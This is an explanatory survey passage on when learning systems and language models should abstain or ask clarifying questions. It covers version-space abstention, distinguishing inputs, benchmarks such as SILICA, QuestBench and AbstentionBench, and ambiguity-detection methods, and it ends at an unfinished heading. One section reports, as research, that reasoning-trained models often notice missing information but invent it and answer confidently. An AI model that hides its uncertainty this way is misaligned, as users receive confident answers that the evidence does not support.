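*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies this rule for programs that learn from labelled examples to sort inputs into two classes. A selective classifier can label an input or decline to. Its coverage is the share of inputs it labels, and its risk is the error rate on those inputs. The paper assumes that the examples contain no errors and that the true rule is in the declared set.

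Under these assumptions, a classifier that labels an input only when every survivor agrees never makes a mistake, because the true rule is one of the survivors. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy with the same guarantee can label more inputs, because a strategy that labels an input on which two survivors disagree will be wrong if the true rule is the survivor that gives the other label.

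They point out that this best possible rule does not come from thresholding a confidence score, the usual way to make a classifier abstain. If 15 of 16 surviving hypotheses give the same answer, for example, a confidence score will probably be high, but the version-space rule still abstains. The rule ignores how likely each hypothesis is and how much a mistake would matter.

A rule this strict might be expected to abstain nearly always. For a finite set of hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that it doesn't, given enough examples. With *m* examples and |*H*| hypotheses, the coverage is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

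1 − (|*H*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*.

With 128 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed coverage is about 91%. With 100 examples, it is only 8%.

In the standard theory, a learner that always answers, using any hypothesis that fits the examples, has an error bound that grows with the logarithm of |*H*| rather than with |*H*| itself. For the same 128 hypotheses and 1,000 examples, that bound is about 0.8%, so the version-space rule may decline up to 9% of inputs to avoid errors on fewer than 1%. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that for some sets of hypotheses, no strategy that guarantees zero errors can do much better.

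With infinitely many hypotheses, the guarantee can disappear. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the points lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and the true rule is a straight line between them. However many labelled points the learner has, a new point on either arc lies slightly outside the shape they span, so some line fits all the labelled points but puts the new one on the wrong side. The learner therefore has to decline every new point. This is a worst case, and coverage recovers for some other data, such as points drawn from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. But it shows that requiring certainty can make a learner useless when there are many possible rules, even if ordinary learning would work well.

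Applying the rule doesn't always require checking every hypothesis. For straight-line classifiers, El-Yaniv and Wiener add the new point to the examples with a positive label and check whether some line still fits, then do the same with a negative label. If both checks succeed, two surviving hypotheses disagree about the point, and the classifier declines to label it. Both checks are quick, even though the version space contains infinitely many lines.

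### Searching for a second program that fits

Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do, uses a similar search for disagreement. The description is often a set of examples. In a lecture, Aldrich, Le Goues and Padhye (2021) state the task as finding a function, built from given components, that produces the right output for each given input. Several functions usually fit, but the user wants only one.

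Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, combined learning from examples with a constraint solver, which either finds values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. Once the solver has found a program *P* that fits the examples, it looks for another program *P*′ and an input *x* such that

*P*′ also fits every example, and *P*(*x*) ≠ *P*′(*x*).

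Such an *x* is a distinguishing input. The method then needs an oracle, which is any source that can supply the correct output for *x*, such as the user. Jha and colleagues also used their method to work out what deliberately obscured code does, and in that case the oracle is the code itself, run on *x*. The answer becomes a new example, and since *P* and *P*′ give different outputs for *x*, it eliminates at least one of them. When the solver proves that no distinguishing input exists, all remaining programs behave identically, so the examples have determined the function within the declared set.

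Suppose a user gives the single example 2 → 4 and the available programs are "double", "square" and "add 2". All three fit. The solver might propose "double", then find that "square" also fits and that the two differ on the input 3, where they give 6 and 9. If the user says that 3 should give 9, only "square" fits both examples. The choice of input matters, because asking about 0 would not have separated "double" from "square", which both give 0.

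The solver can stop even if several programs remain, as long as they all give the same output for every input. For example, "*x* + *x*" and "2 × *x*" are different programs, but the difference is irrelevant in Jakovác and Telcs's sense because no input distinguishes them. The search is still stricter than the version-space rule for a single query, because it requires agreement on every possible input. If the user needs the output for only one input, the solver can set *x* to that input and look only for a second program that gives a different output.

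A coding agent could use the full search when it writes code that will run many times. For example, a user's request for a script that cleans up stale branches could mean "delete stale branches that are merged" or "delete all stale branches." These readings give different results only in a repository with an unmerged stale branch, so such a repository is a distinguishing input. The agent could describe that case and ask the user what should happen. That question is probably easier to answer than a general one about what "clean up" means.

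### Language models and the elimination test

*SILICA* (Xu and Guan, 2026) tests whether language models can apply the version-space rule when the prompt contains everything they need. Each problem concerns an invented language defined by eight yes-or-no features, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible languages. Four of the features each swap the meanings of a pair of words, and the other four control grammar, such as whether a sentence begins with its subject or its verb. A logical rule in the prompt excludes half of the languages, and three dictionary entries each halve the remainder, leaving 16.

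In one of the problems, the words "helu" and "vuga" mean "fox" and "owl", but not necessarily in that order. The dictionary entries are "pudo" for red, "levu" for see and "reze" for dog. Each entry settles one feature. Xu and Guan call these features *M*, *V* and *D* and code each as 0 or 1. Here *M* = 0, *V* = 0 and *D* = 1.

The rule has a condition, which holds if an odd number of the three features equal 1 and *M* equals *V*. If the condition holds, the rule determines which noun means "fox". If it fails, the rule determines the word order instead. In this problem it holds, and the rule gives "helu" the meaning "fox". The elimination goes as follows:

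| Information used | Languages left |
|---|---|
| Eight yes-or-no features | 256 |
| The rule in the prompt | 128 |
| "pudo" means red | 64 |
| "levu" means see | 32 |
| "reze" means dog | 16 |

All 16 surviving languages translate "helu" as "fox", so a model asked for the word's meaning should answer. A model asked about word order should abstain, because eight of the languages put the subject first and the other eight put the verb first. The hidden language that Xu and Guan sampled for this problem puts the subject first, but a model that guessed "subject first" would still fail the item, because the evidence doesn't support the guess.

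Every set of evidence comes with two such queries, one that the model should answer and one on which it should abstain. The two share the same dictionary and rule, and differ only in the query and the matching answer format. This pairing blocks shortcuts that had spoiled two earlier versions of the test. In one, a simple procedure that ignored the content of the dictionary entries was 93% accurate at deciding whether to answer or abstain. In the other, the number of surviving languages revealed the correct decision, so in the final version exactly 16 always survive.

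The benchmark has 12,288 records in 6,144 pairs. They come from 192 templates, so there are far fewer distinct problems than records. The shortcuts that Xu and Guan tried on the final version all scored exactly 50% on the decision. A conventional program that read only the prompt got all 12,288 records right, so missing evidence can't explain a model's failures.

#### How Xu and Guan score the models

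A model can abstain on most underdetermined items simply by abstaining on everything, so Xu and Guan use several measures:

- The decision signal is the share of answerable items that the model answers minus the share of underdetermined items that it answers. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one whose decision to answer has nothing to do with whether the evidence settles the matter.
- Payload accuracy is how often the model gives the right content when it answers an answerable item. Guessing gives 0.5.
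- Balanced strict joint accuracy averages the share of answerable items that the model answers correctly and the share of underdetermined items on which it abstains. Always abstaining scores 0.5, and always answering with a guess scores 0.25.
- A complete group requires correct responses to eight linked items, made up of four sets of evidence with two queries each.

The main test ran eight open models, with up to 32 billion parameters each, on 1,536 of the records. The prompt spelled out the elimination procedure and told the models to reason silently and give only the final response. Results from four models were not counted because too many of their responses were badly formatted. The other four, all from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, did not distinguish answerable from underdetermined items.

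| Model | Decision signal | Payload accuracy | Balanced strict joint accuracy | Complete groups, of 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.000 | 0.497 | 0.249 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | −0.010 | 0.497 | 0.376 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.005 | 0.522 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, no visible reasoning | −0.005 | 0.489 | 0.408 | 0 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion, visible reasoning | 0.431 | 0.878 | 0.671 | 11 |
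| Qwen3, 1.7 billion, visible reasoning | 0.029 | 0.447 | 0.279 | 0 |

Balanced strict joint accuracy rises with model size in the first three rows only because the larger models abstain more. The 7-billion model answered every item. The 32-billion model answered 3.0% of the answerable items and 2.5% of the underdetermined ones. Its score of 0.495 is slightly below what a program that always abstained would get.

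The 235-billion-parameter model did much better when it could write out its reasoning first. Its scores imply that it answered about 73% of the answerable items and 30% of the underdetermined ones. With reasoning switched off, it answered about 35% of both kinds. It used an average of 5,427 tokens (word fragments) per item with reasoning and 13 without.

The 235-billion model completed 11 of 192 groups on a strict measure that requires all eight items in a group to be right. A model that got each item right two times in three, with its errors spread at random, would complete about eight groups. The 235-billion model's errors therefore seem to be scattered over many templates rather than confined to a few hard ones. It handles the elimination fairly well but not reliably, which matters for an agent that has to make many such decisions in one session.

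Letting a model write at length was not enough on its own. The 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 3,868 tokens per item and stayed close to chance. Xu and Guan also gave two of the Qwen2.5 models a scratchpad. It made the 32-billion-parameter model answer more often, but no better at telling which items were answerable. The model answered 84.5% of the answerable items, up from 2.5% in a matching run without the scratchpad, but it answered underdetermined items almost as often. Its balanced strict joint accuracy fell from 0.495 to 0.264.

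Lack of computing power is not a convincing explanation. Checking all 256 languages takes thousands of logical operations, but a model that has figured out how the rule works can decide whether to answer or abstain with at most four operations on the three features that the dictionary reveals. Telling the Qwen2.5 models about this shortcut didn't help them either.

#### How far the result carries

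The result is weak evidence about the best current systems. The large models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Only one large model was allowed to reason at length, and Xu and Guan ran it in a compressed form that may have reduced its accuracy. They also describe the extra runs with visible reasoning as exploratory.

An agent that can run code could solve the problem even more easily by writing a short program that lists the 256 languages, applies the rule and the dictionary, and compares the answers from the languages that remain. Xu and Guan acknowledge that such an agent could get a perfect score, so they would treat the test as measuring something else in that case. But the method is useful to anyone building an agent, since the agent can avoid careless mistakes by using a program for the elimination.

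Listing the possible goals remains hard. Xu and Guan list every possible language in their prompts and explain exactly how the evidence bears on each, and their claims hold only within that list. A user who types "delete the stale branch" provides no such list or explanation, so the agent has to come up with the possible goals itself, or approximate the list by generating several readings and comparing them.

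### Finding the missing variable

A model can recognize that a problem is underspecified without knowing what information is missing. *QuestBench* tests whether models can identify that information, using problems that lack only one fact needed for the answer. Like Huang and colleagues, it defines a problem as underspecified when the constraints and known values don't determine the target variable. It adds the idea of a sufficient variable, one whose value would determine the target.

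In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the user wants to know how many she has now. If *x*₀ is the number she started with and *x*₁ the number she ate, the answer is *y* = *x*₀ − *x*₁ with *x*₁ = 1. Every starting number of at least one fits the story, and different starting numbers give different answers, so a system following the version-space rule would abstain. The sufficient variable is *x*₀, and asking about *x*₁ would be useless because the story already gives its value.

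The benchmark turns this into a multiple-choice test, with one option for each question the model could ask and another for asking nothing. It has four sets of problems: logic puzzles about an imaginary person's traits, planning problems with stacks of blocks, and school mathematics in words and in equations. In some of the planning problems, the missing information doesn't affect what the model should do. The model doesn't know exactly how the blocks start out, but every starting position consistent with the description has the same shortest plan, so the right choice is to ask nothing.

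The experiments ran from June 2024 to March 2025, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The best models chose a correct question more than 90% of the time in school mathematics, but about half the time in logic and planning. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 50% on logic and 42% on planning, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 37% and 47%. An ordinary search program that worked backwards from the target through up to ten steps scored 99.8% on logic and 94% on planning. As with the invented languages, a system that can turn the request into a formal problem has a better tool than unaided reasoning.

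Difficulty with the underlying problems explains only part of the failure. When the researchers kept only the puzzles that a model could solve once the missing fact was restored, accuracy at choosing which question to ask rose by several points in planning for most models, but hardly changed in logic. A model could therefore reason well from complete information and still fail to identify which piece was missing.

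Noticing a gap was also a different skill from locating it. In another experiment, the models had to solve complete problems and reply "not sure" to incomplete ones. About 42% of the planning problems were incomplete, but when not prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o replied "not sure" to 0.7% of the problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.6%. Across models and problems, success at noticing that something was missing correlated only weakly with success at picking the right question, with a rank correlation of about 0.1 in logic and planning and below 0.3 in mathematics.

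Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking did much better when it was given questions to choose from. On the mathematics problems in equation form, it picked the correct question from a list 97% of the time. When it instead had to say "not sure" if a problem of the same kind was incomplete, its F1 score was 22 out of 100, while labelling problems at random would have scored 43. (F1 combines how many of the incomplete problems a model catches with how often its "not sure" is right.) The model could evidently work out which number was missing, but when nothing prompted it to ask, it usually gave an answer anyway. An agent that receives an ordinary instruction is in the same position, because it has no list of questions to choose from.

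### What reasoning training does to abstention

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied that second situation on a much larger scale. They assembled 20 sets of questions, with more than 35,000 that a model should not answer outright. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much medicine to give it at a stated dose per kilogram. For mathematics and science, the researchers took standard test problems and deleted everything before the final question. They used another language model to judge whether each response abstained, which meant asking for clarification, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing. Its judgments matched human labels 88% of the time.

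Two models trained to reason at length correctly abstained 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. The reasoning models were a version of DeepSeek R1 built on Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1, built on Qwen2.5 32B. The drop appeared even in mathematics and science, where the training had improved their performance. The models often invented the missing information and carried on.

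Longer reasoning didn't fix this. As Kirichenko and colleagues raised s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, but it abstained on unanswerable ones no more often, or even less often, depending on the problem set. The pattern was less clear for OpenAI's o1, whose reasoning the researchers couldn't inspect.

This result can be consistent with Xu and Guan's finding that their large model could tell the two kinds of item apart only when it reasoned, because the two studies changed different things. Xu and Guan switched visible reasoning on and off in a single trained model, while Kirichenko and colleagues compared models before and after training for reasoning. Reasoning may help a model detect that a question is open, and the training that produced the reasoning may also make the model less likely to report it.

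The prompts differed too. Xu and Guan told their models exactly when to abstain and gave them a standard way to do it. Kirichenko and colleagues only asked the question in their main experiments. When they added a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) describing when to abstain, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often when they should have, with little loss of precision. They doubt that this fixes the underlying problem. The prompt also names the kinds of gap to look for, so it may not help much with kinds it omits.

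Kirichenko and colleagues mainly report recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. By recall alone, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model would look excellent on the invented languages, at 97.5%, but it abstained just as readily when the answer was settled. The same model was among the best on average in their tests. However, they also checked for indiscriminate abstention and found that models seldom abstained on their questions when they should have answered. The decline after reasoning training also appeared in a score that penalises unnecessary abstention. It is therefore probably real and not just a change in how freely the models abstain, though the evidence comes from two reasoning models from early 2025.

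Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that models abstain less after reasoning training because it typically rewards correct final answers on problems that all have one, so declining never earns a reward. They measured abstention after each training stage of Tülu 3, a series of openly published models, and found that it fell at the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. On questions with missing context, though, abstention had already dropped sharply at an earlier stage, when the model was learning to imitate example responses, perhaps because those examples included few incomplete questions.

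The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge found more expressions of uncertainty when it was given the reasoning along with the final answer. Doubt in the reasoning is a noisy signal, because s1.1's training encourages it to write "Wait" and question itself even on answerable problems. Still, in many of these failures, the model seems to have noticed the gap but not reported it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models register internally whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't.

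## Comparing several readings generated by the model

When nobody has listed the possible goals, an agent can use a language model to generate candidates. The agent samples several plans or answers for the same instruction and groups those that would have the same effect. More than one group suggests that the instruction doesn't fully specify the goal.

An agent told to delete the stale branch might list the branches, draft ten plans, and try each on a copy of the repository. It then groups the plans that leave the copy in the same state, even if their commands differ. If six plans delete the merged branch, three delete both, and one deletes the unmerged branch, the agent has three groups and a reason to ask which was meant. If all ten delete the merged branch, the test detects no ambiguity, although the other goals still fit the instruction. It can miss those goals because it compares only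 the plans the model happened to produce, whereas elimination checks every goal on the list.

### Running programs to see whether they agree

Code suits this test because an agent can run the candidate programs and compare what they do. *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that when a requirement is clear, the programs a model writes for it usually behave alike even if their text differs. Its example of an unclear requirement is a request for a function that sorts a list, without specifying ascending or descending order.

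ClarifyGPT first prompts the model for difficult test inputs and makes many more by applying small random changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. It then samples several programs and runs them on these inputs. If the programs' outputs all match, it returns one of the programs. Otherwise, it groups the programs by their outputs and shows the model one from each group. The model identifies how they differ and writes questions for the user.

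With GPT-4, the check flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems. Ten people answered the resulting questions, about three per problem. With their answers, GPT-4 solved 80.8% of all 427 problems on the first attempt, up from 71.0%. GPT-Engineer, which asks questions about every requirement, clear or not, reached 73.8%.

These gains don't show that the 140 requirements were ambiguous. The people who answered could see test cases with the expected outputs, so their answers could also correct a program that implemented a clear requirement incorrectly. GPT-4 failed 29% of the problems without help, and programs can produce different outputs because of bugs as well as different interpretations of the requirement.

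*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) makes a related criticism of ClarifyGPT and two other projects: TiCoder, which uses tests to help users state what they want, and ClarifyCoder, which trains models to ask clarifying questions. It says their evaluations mostly measure whether the final code improves and show little about which kinds of ambiguity a model recognises. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) comes closer to testing the premise. It found that ambiguous requirements make generated programs less consistent, both within one model and between models, and it recommends treating large differences in the programs' behaviour as a warning sign.

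### Choosing the question that splits the candidates

ClarifyGPT lets the model choose what to ask. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the candidates to calculate how informative each question would be.

They divide a problem statement into requirements *R*, which every acceptable solution must meet, and context, which only makes some solutions more likely. Let *H* be the set of all solutions that meet *R*, and *H*\* the set that the user would accept. The task is ambiguous if *H* contains all of *H*\* plus at least one solution the user would reject. The definition rightly leaves out permissive goals, but a system can't apply it directly because the system doesn't know *H*\*.

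The method therefore works with a sample from *H*:

1. Sample *N* candidate solutions that fit the problem statement.
2. Sample *M* candidate questions.
3. Work out what answer each candidate solution implies for each question.
4. From these answers, estimate each question's expected information gain, and subtract the cost of asking it.
5. Put the question with the highest result to the user.
6. Add the user's answer to the problem statement and repeat with new candidates.

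The information gain in step 4 is the expected fall in uncertainty about which solution is right. Suppose there are *N* equally likely candidates, so the uncertainty (entropy) at the start is log *N*. A question divides them into groups of sizes *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, one for each answer. Answer *i* comes up with probability *nᵢ*/*N* and leaves *nᵢ* candidates, with entropy log *nᵢ*. The expected gain is

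log *N* − Σ (*nᵢ*/*N*) log *nᵢ* = −Σ (*nᵢ*/*N*) log (*nᵢ*/*N*).

The right-hand side is the entropy of the answer itself, so the most informative question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict.

Kobalczyk and colleagues' examples of ambiguous coding problems include writing a function to "remove all elements that occur more than once" from a list. Given 4, 4, 3, 5, 5, the function could return only 3, or keep one copy of each number and return 4, 3, 5. Suppose a model has written eight equally likely candidate programs, which gives 3 bits of uncertainty. If four return the first result and four return the second, asking the user which result is correct leaves four programs, or 2 bits, whatever the answer. The question therefore provides 1 bit of information.

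Suppose the agent asks about an empty list instead, and seven programs return an empty list while one reports an error. There is a one-in-eight chance that the answer leaves only one program, a gain of all 3 bits. Otherwise seven programs remain and the gain is 0.19 bits. The average gain is about 0.54 bits, roughly half that of the first question.

A question that splits the candidates into *n* equal groups gains log₂ *n* bits, so one that sorts the eight programs into four pairs gains 2 bits. Asking the user to pick one of the eight would gain all 3 bits, but the user would have to read eight programs. Kobalczyk and colleagues therefore favour questions with a few possible answers that split the candidates evenly.

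They deliberately treat all candidates as equally likely, because the model's own probabilities may reflect what most people want rather than what this user wants. They tested this choice in a game of twenty questions, shortened to ten, in which a model had to guess an animal. The score depended on the true animal's place in a ranked list of ten guesses, from 10 for first place to 0 if it was missing.

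| How the model chose its questions | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote one question | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Wrote five and picked one itself | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| Highest gain, candidates weighted by the model's probabilities | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Highest gain, candidates weighted equally | 6.2 | 6.8 |

Equal weights did best with both models, but GPT-4o mini did almost as well when it picked from its own five questions.

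In the coding experiments, one kind of question asked for the correct output for a given input, much like the distinguishing inputs used in program synthesis. A reference program answered in place of a user. Kobalczyk and colleagues used problems from HumanEval and the harder APPS set, keeping only those the models didn't always solve. The table shows the percentage of sampled programs that passed hidden tests.

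| Model and problem set | No questions | Four questions, no selection | Four questions, highest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, HumanEval | 47 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
| GPT-4o mini, HumanEval | 71 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, APPS | 32–33 | 69.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, APPS | 35–36 | 75.1 | 87.2 |

Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that selecting questions this way matters less for more capable models. That holds on HumanEval, but on APPS the stronger model gained more than the weaker one. The two models tested are now old, so it is unclear how much a current model would gain.

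The method assumes somebody has already decided the task is ambiguous. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave open how to make that decision and when to stop asking questions. They also acknowledge that the answers can help on unambiguous problems, because worked examples steer a weak model towards correct code. An agent could stop once every candidate implies the same answer to every question, since the gain from asking is then zero. But it would also stop if the model failed to generate a candidate that differed from the rest, even if the task were still ambiguous.

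### Rare readings and rare mistakes

Comparing samples can fail to reveal an ambiguity if the model rarely produces one of the readings. Suppose it produces a second reading of an underdetermined instruction in 5% of samples. There is about a 60% chance that none of ten samples will include that reading, because 0.95¹⁰ is about 0.6. The agent would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it.

If the instruction is clear but one program in twenty has a bug that changes its output, ten samples will disagree about 40% of the time, and 59 samples will disagree about 95% of the time. Drawing more samples therefore catches more uncommon readings but also raises more false alarms, and the outputs alone don't show whether a program that differs reflects another reading or a mistake. Ignoring outputs that only a few programs produce would prevent many false alarms but would also hide uncommon readings.

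In practice, the total amount of disagreement is a poor guide to whether an instruction is ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested common measures of a model's uncertainty and found lower scores on ambiguous questions than on questions the model got wrong, because the model had settled on one reading. Questions with many legitimate answers raised the scores. A detector that relied on such a score would tend to flag "write a poem", which many different poems would satisfy, and miss the ambiguity in "delete the stale branch" if the model had settled on one branch.

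### Separating open instructions from weak answers

One remedy is to settle the reading first and see whether the disagreement disappears. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, have a model write several clarifications of a question, each fixing one reading. A model then answers the question several times under each clarification. For a question *X*, clarifications *C* and answers *Y*, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

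H(*Y* | *X*) = I(*Y*; *C* | *X*) + E[H(*Y* | *X*, *C*)].

The first part measures how much the answer depends on which clarification is given, which estimates the ambiguity. The second part is the uncertainty that remains once the clarification is fixed, which estimates the model's own uncertainty.

Suppose a model gives two answers equally often, so the entropy of its answers is 1 bit. If it always gives the first answer under one reading of the question and the second under the other, the whole bit comes from ambiguity. If it gives each answer half the time under both readings, the whole bit comes from the model's own uncertainty. Samples of answers to the original question would look the same in both cases.

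Hou and colleagues tested the split on AmbigQA, a set of factual questions that people have labelled as ambiguous or clear. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question scores higher than a randomly chosen clear one, so guessing gives 50%. Their ambiguity estimate scored 71.7%, while the total spread of answers to the original question scored 54.9%. On a set of deliberately ambiguous instructions, the figures were 81.3% and 66.0%.

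Supplying the true readings from the datasets instead of generated ones raised the scores to 89.8% and 96.7%. A real system doesn't have the true readings, so these scores are upper limits, but they suggest that finding the readings was the hard part.

Better models have not obviously solved this problem. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) ran the same method with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and got 72.0% on AmbigQA. The set-ups differ, so this figure is only roughly comparable with the earlier one.

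Nahum and colleagues argue that the answers themselves cause some of the errors. A model that can correctly date the end of the American version of *The Office*, but not the British one, may give the same year for both, which hides the ambiguity. It may also give different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing, which makes an unambiguous question look ambiguous. When Nahum and colleagues kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them, the AUROC on AmbigQA moved by up to 4.2 points, though it should have stayed the same if the method measured only the question.

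They therefore measure ambiguity from the readings alone, without generating answers. Their method generates clarifications, merges those that mean the same thing, optionally estimates how likely each reading is, and computes the entropy over the readings. Across factual questions, questions about images and requests for database queries, its best version averaged 63.3%, against 60.9% for the best method that used answers. It also needed much less computation. For database requests, it used about 196 output tokens per question, while Hou and colleagues' method used 5,073. But at 63.3%, the detector would still rank a clear question as more ambiguous than an ambiguous one more than a third of the time.

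Counting readings can flag ambiguities that don't affect which action an agent should choose. Nahum and colleagues note that "the tallest building in the world" can mean the one with the highest tip or the one with the highest occupied floor, and that both may describe the same building. They still count the question as ambiguous because the difference could matter later in the conversation, but an agent that only has to name the building has no reason to ask yet. Comparing effects is probably better when the agent can observe them, for example by trying plans on a copy of a repository. Comparing readings makes more sense when the answers depend on facts that the model may not know.

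Models also differ in how much their outputs vary for reasons unrelated to the goal. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, split the variation in numerical answers into a share due to what the user wants, a share due to how the user words it, and a remainder. Suppose two requests with different aims each come in two wordings. The average answers are 10 and 12 for the first request and 20 and 22 for the second, and repeated answers to the same prompt have a variance of 4. The difference in aim contributes a variance of 25, the wording 1 and the remainder 4, so the shares are 83%, 3% and 13%.

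One study used 24 estimation questions on subjects such as travel and personal finance, with 12 versions of each that changed the quantities involved. Translating each question through a chain of languages and back into English produced ten wordings, and the models gave 25 answers to every prompt. Differences in what the user wanted accounted for about 20% of the variation in answers from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and about 50% in three larger Llama and Gemma models.

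The larger models' answers also varied more with the wording. For the two small models, most of the variation was in the remainder, so a difference between two of their answers is little evidence that the instruction underdetermines the goal. Some of this remainder is legitimate, because the questions asked for rough estimates.

Kunievsky and Evans test whether a model's answers stay consistent across wordings. They don't try to detect when an instruction leaves the goal open. A model that took "the stale branch" to mean the merged one in every wording would score well on their measure but be useless for detecting that the goal was open.

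### Readings that the model does not produce

In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) formalize this problem. They define a question's world ambiguity as the number of correct answers it admits, and its model ambiguity as the number of those a particular model can give. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that can give only the second has no other answer to compare it with. On AmbigQA, larger models tended to find more of the valid answers, but even the best found far fewer, on average, than the questions admit.

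The CircleClar method estimates which answers a model can support. It asks the model several times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a clarified question that should lead to it, then answers that question several times without being told the intended answer. The method keeps an answer if the model gives it more often than any other and often enough to pass a threshold. In 7 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, CircleClar recovered the model's set of valid answers better than the alternatives.

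This check removes candidates that come from confusion, because the model will often fail to return to them. It can't add a film that the model has no information about. Tang and colleagues argue that a model with only one reading differs from a model with two because it has no alternative to act on. That is a fair description of what the model can do, but the user's question is just as ambiguous when the model finds only one reading, and the user gets one answer with no hint of the other. A coding agent is better placed because it can list the branches instead of having to remember them.

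Many detectors ask a model to rephrase the question and then check whether the answers change. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detect Before You Disambiguate* that a model has to interpret a question in order to rephrase it. Even a model that can generate several readings may therefore drop all but one at this step. Asked to reword "When did the team win the championship?", it may name a particular team, and every answer will then agree.

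The edits require no understanding of the question. Fixed rules swap a word for a dictionary synonym, expand "who's" to "who is", put "Hey so" in front, or change "when" to "at what time". The method then pools the answers to the original and edited questions and measures how much they disagree. In Hadamard's terms, it treats instability under harmless rewording as a sign that the solution isn't unique. A weak model can be unstable on a clear question too, so false alarms are possible.

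Across four question sets and models of up to 27 billion parameters, the rule-based version averaged an AUROC of 62% to 64%, depending on the model. Methods that only sampled answers to the original question averaged 53% to 59%. On AmbigQA questions with a Wikipedia passage attached, two of the three models stayed close to chance even with the edits.

Another approach is to ask the model for more varied candidates. When Kobalczyk and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a "diverse, and representative" set of ten animals, the average estimated gain over 330 test questions rose from 0.46 to 0.57, so the animals differed in more of the ways the questions covered. With 30 animals, the same request raised the average only from 0.58 to 0.60.

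*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes DivDis, a method that trains image and text classifiers to find different rules that fit the same training data. If every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can get a perfect score by using either the animal or the background. DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head must label the training images correctly, but training also pushes the heads' predictions on new, unlabelled images towards statistical independence. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because one head could reverse another's answers while using the same feature. A person then labels a few of the new images on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right.

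Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs in which every waterbird in the training set appeared over water and every landbird over land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each classifier handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, while a pair of networks trained separately in the ordinary way scored 34.8%. Using labels to choose the better of those two networks raised the score only to 36.0%, because both had learned to rely on the background. Similarly, asking the user a clarifying question helps little if all the candidates the model is choosing between share one reading of the instruction.

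DivDis needs new images for which the rules predict different labels, such as a cow in a desert, although nobody has to label them in advance. Without such images, training does not push the heads towards different rules. For the script that cleans up stale branches, the equivalent would be a collection of real repositories, some with unmerged stale branches.

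## Signals of missing information inside the model

If all ten of an agent's sampled plans delete the merged branch, comparing them doesn't reveal that the instruction was ambiguous. But the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text, may still contain some trace of the second branch. Researchers look for such traces.

A classifier may be able to detect from a model's activations that an instruction is missing information, even if the model makes no use of that signal. And even if the model does use it, an agent that asks a question whenever the signal appears may not do its job any better. There is fairly strong evidence that the signal can be read from activations, at least for some kinds of missing information, but much weaker evidence that models use it or that acting on it helps.

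### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer it has a list of several thousand numbers for every token, called the hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these lists. Researchers run the model on questions they have labelled as answerable or unanswerable, record the hidden state *h* at one layer, and choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

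*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

is close to 1 for unanswerable questions and close to 0 for answerable ones. The model itself does not change.

The product *w*·*h* is the sum of each number in the hidden state times its weight. Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1, and *b* were zero. The state (1.5, 1) would then give 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2 and a *p* of 0.88, while (0.5, 2) would give −1 and a *p* of 0.27.

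A probe may only be detecting vocabulary if the unanswerable questions in a dataset tend to use different words from the answerable ones. Researchers can check for this by training a second classifier on a bag of words, a record of which words a text contains that ignores their order. If that classifier does equally well, the two kinds of question can be told apart without the hidden state.

### Which gaps a probe can find

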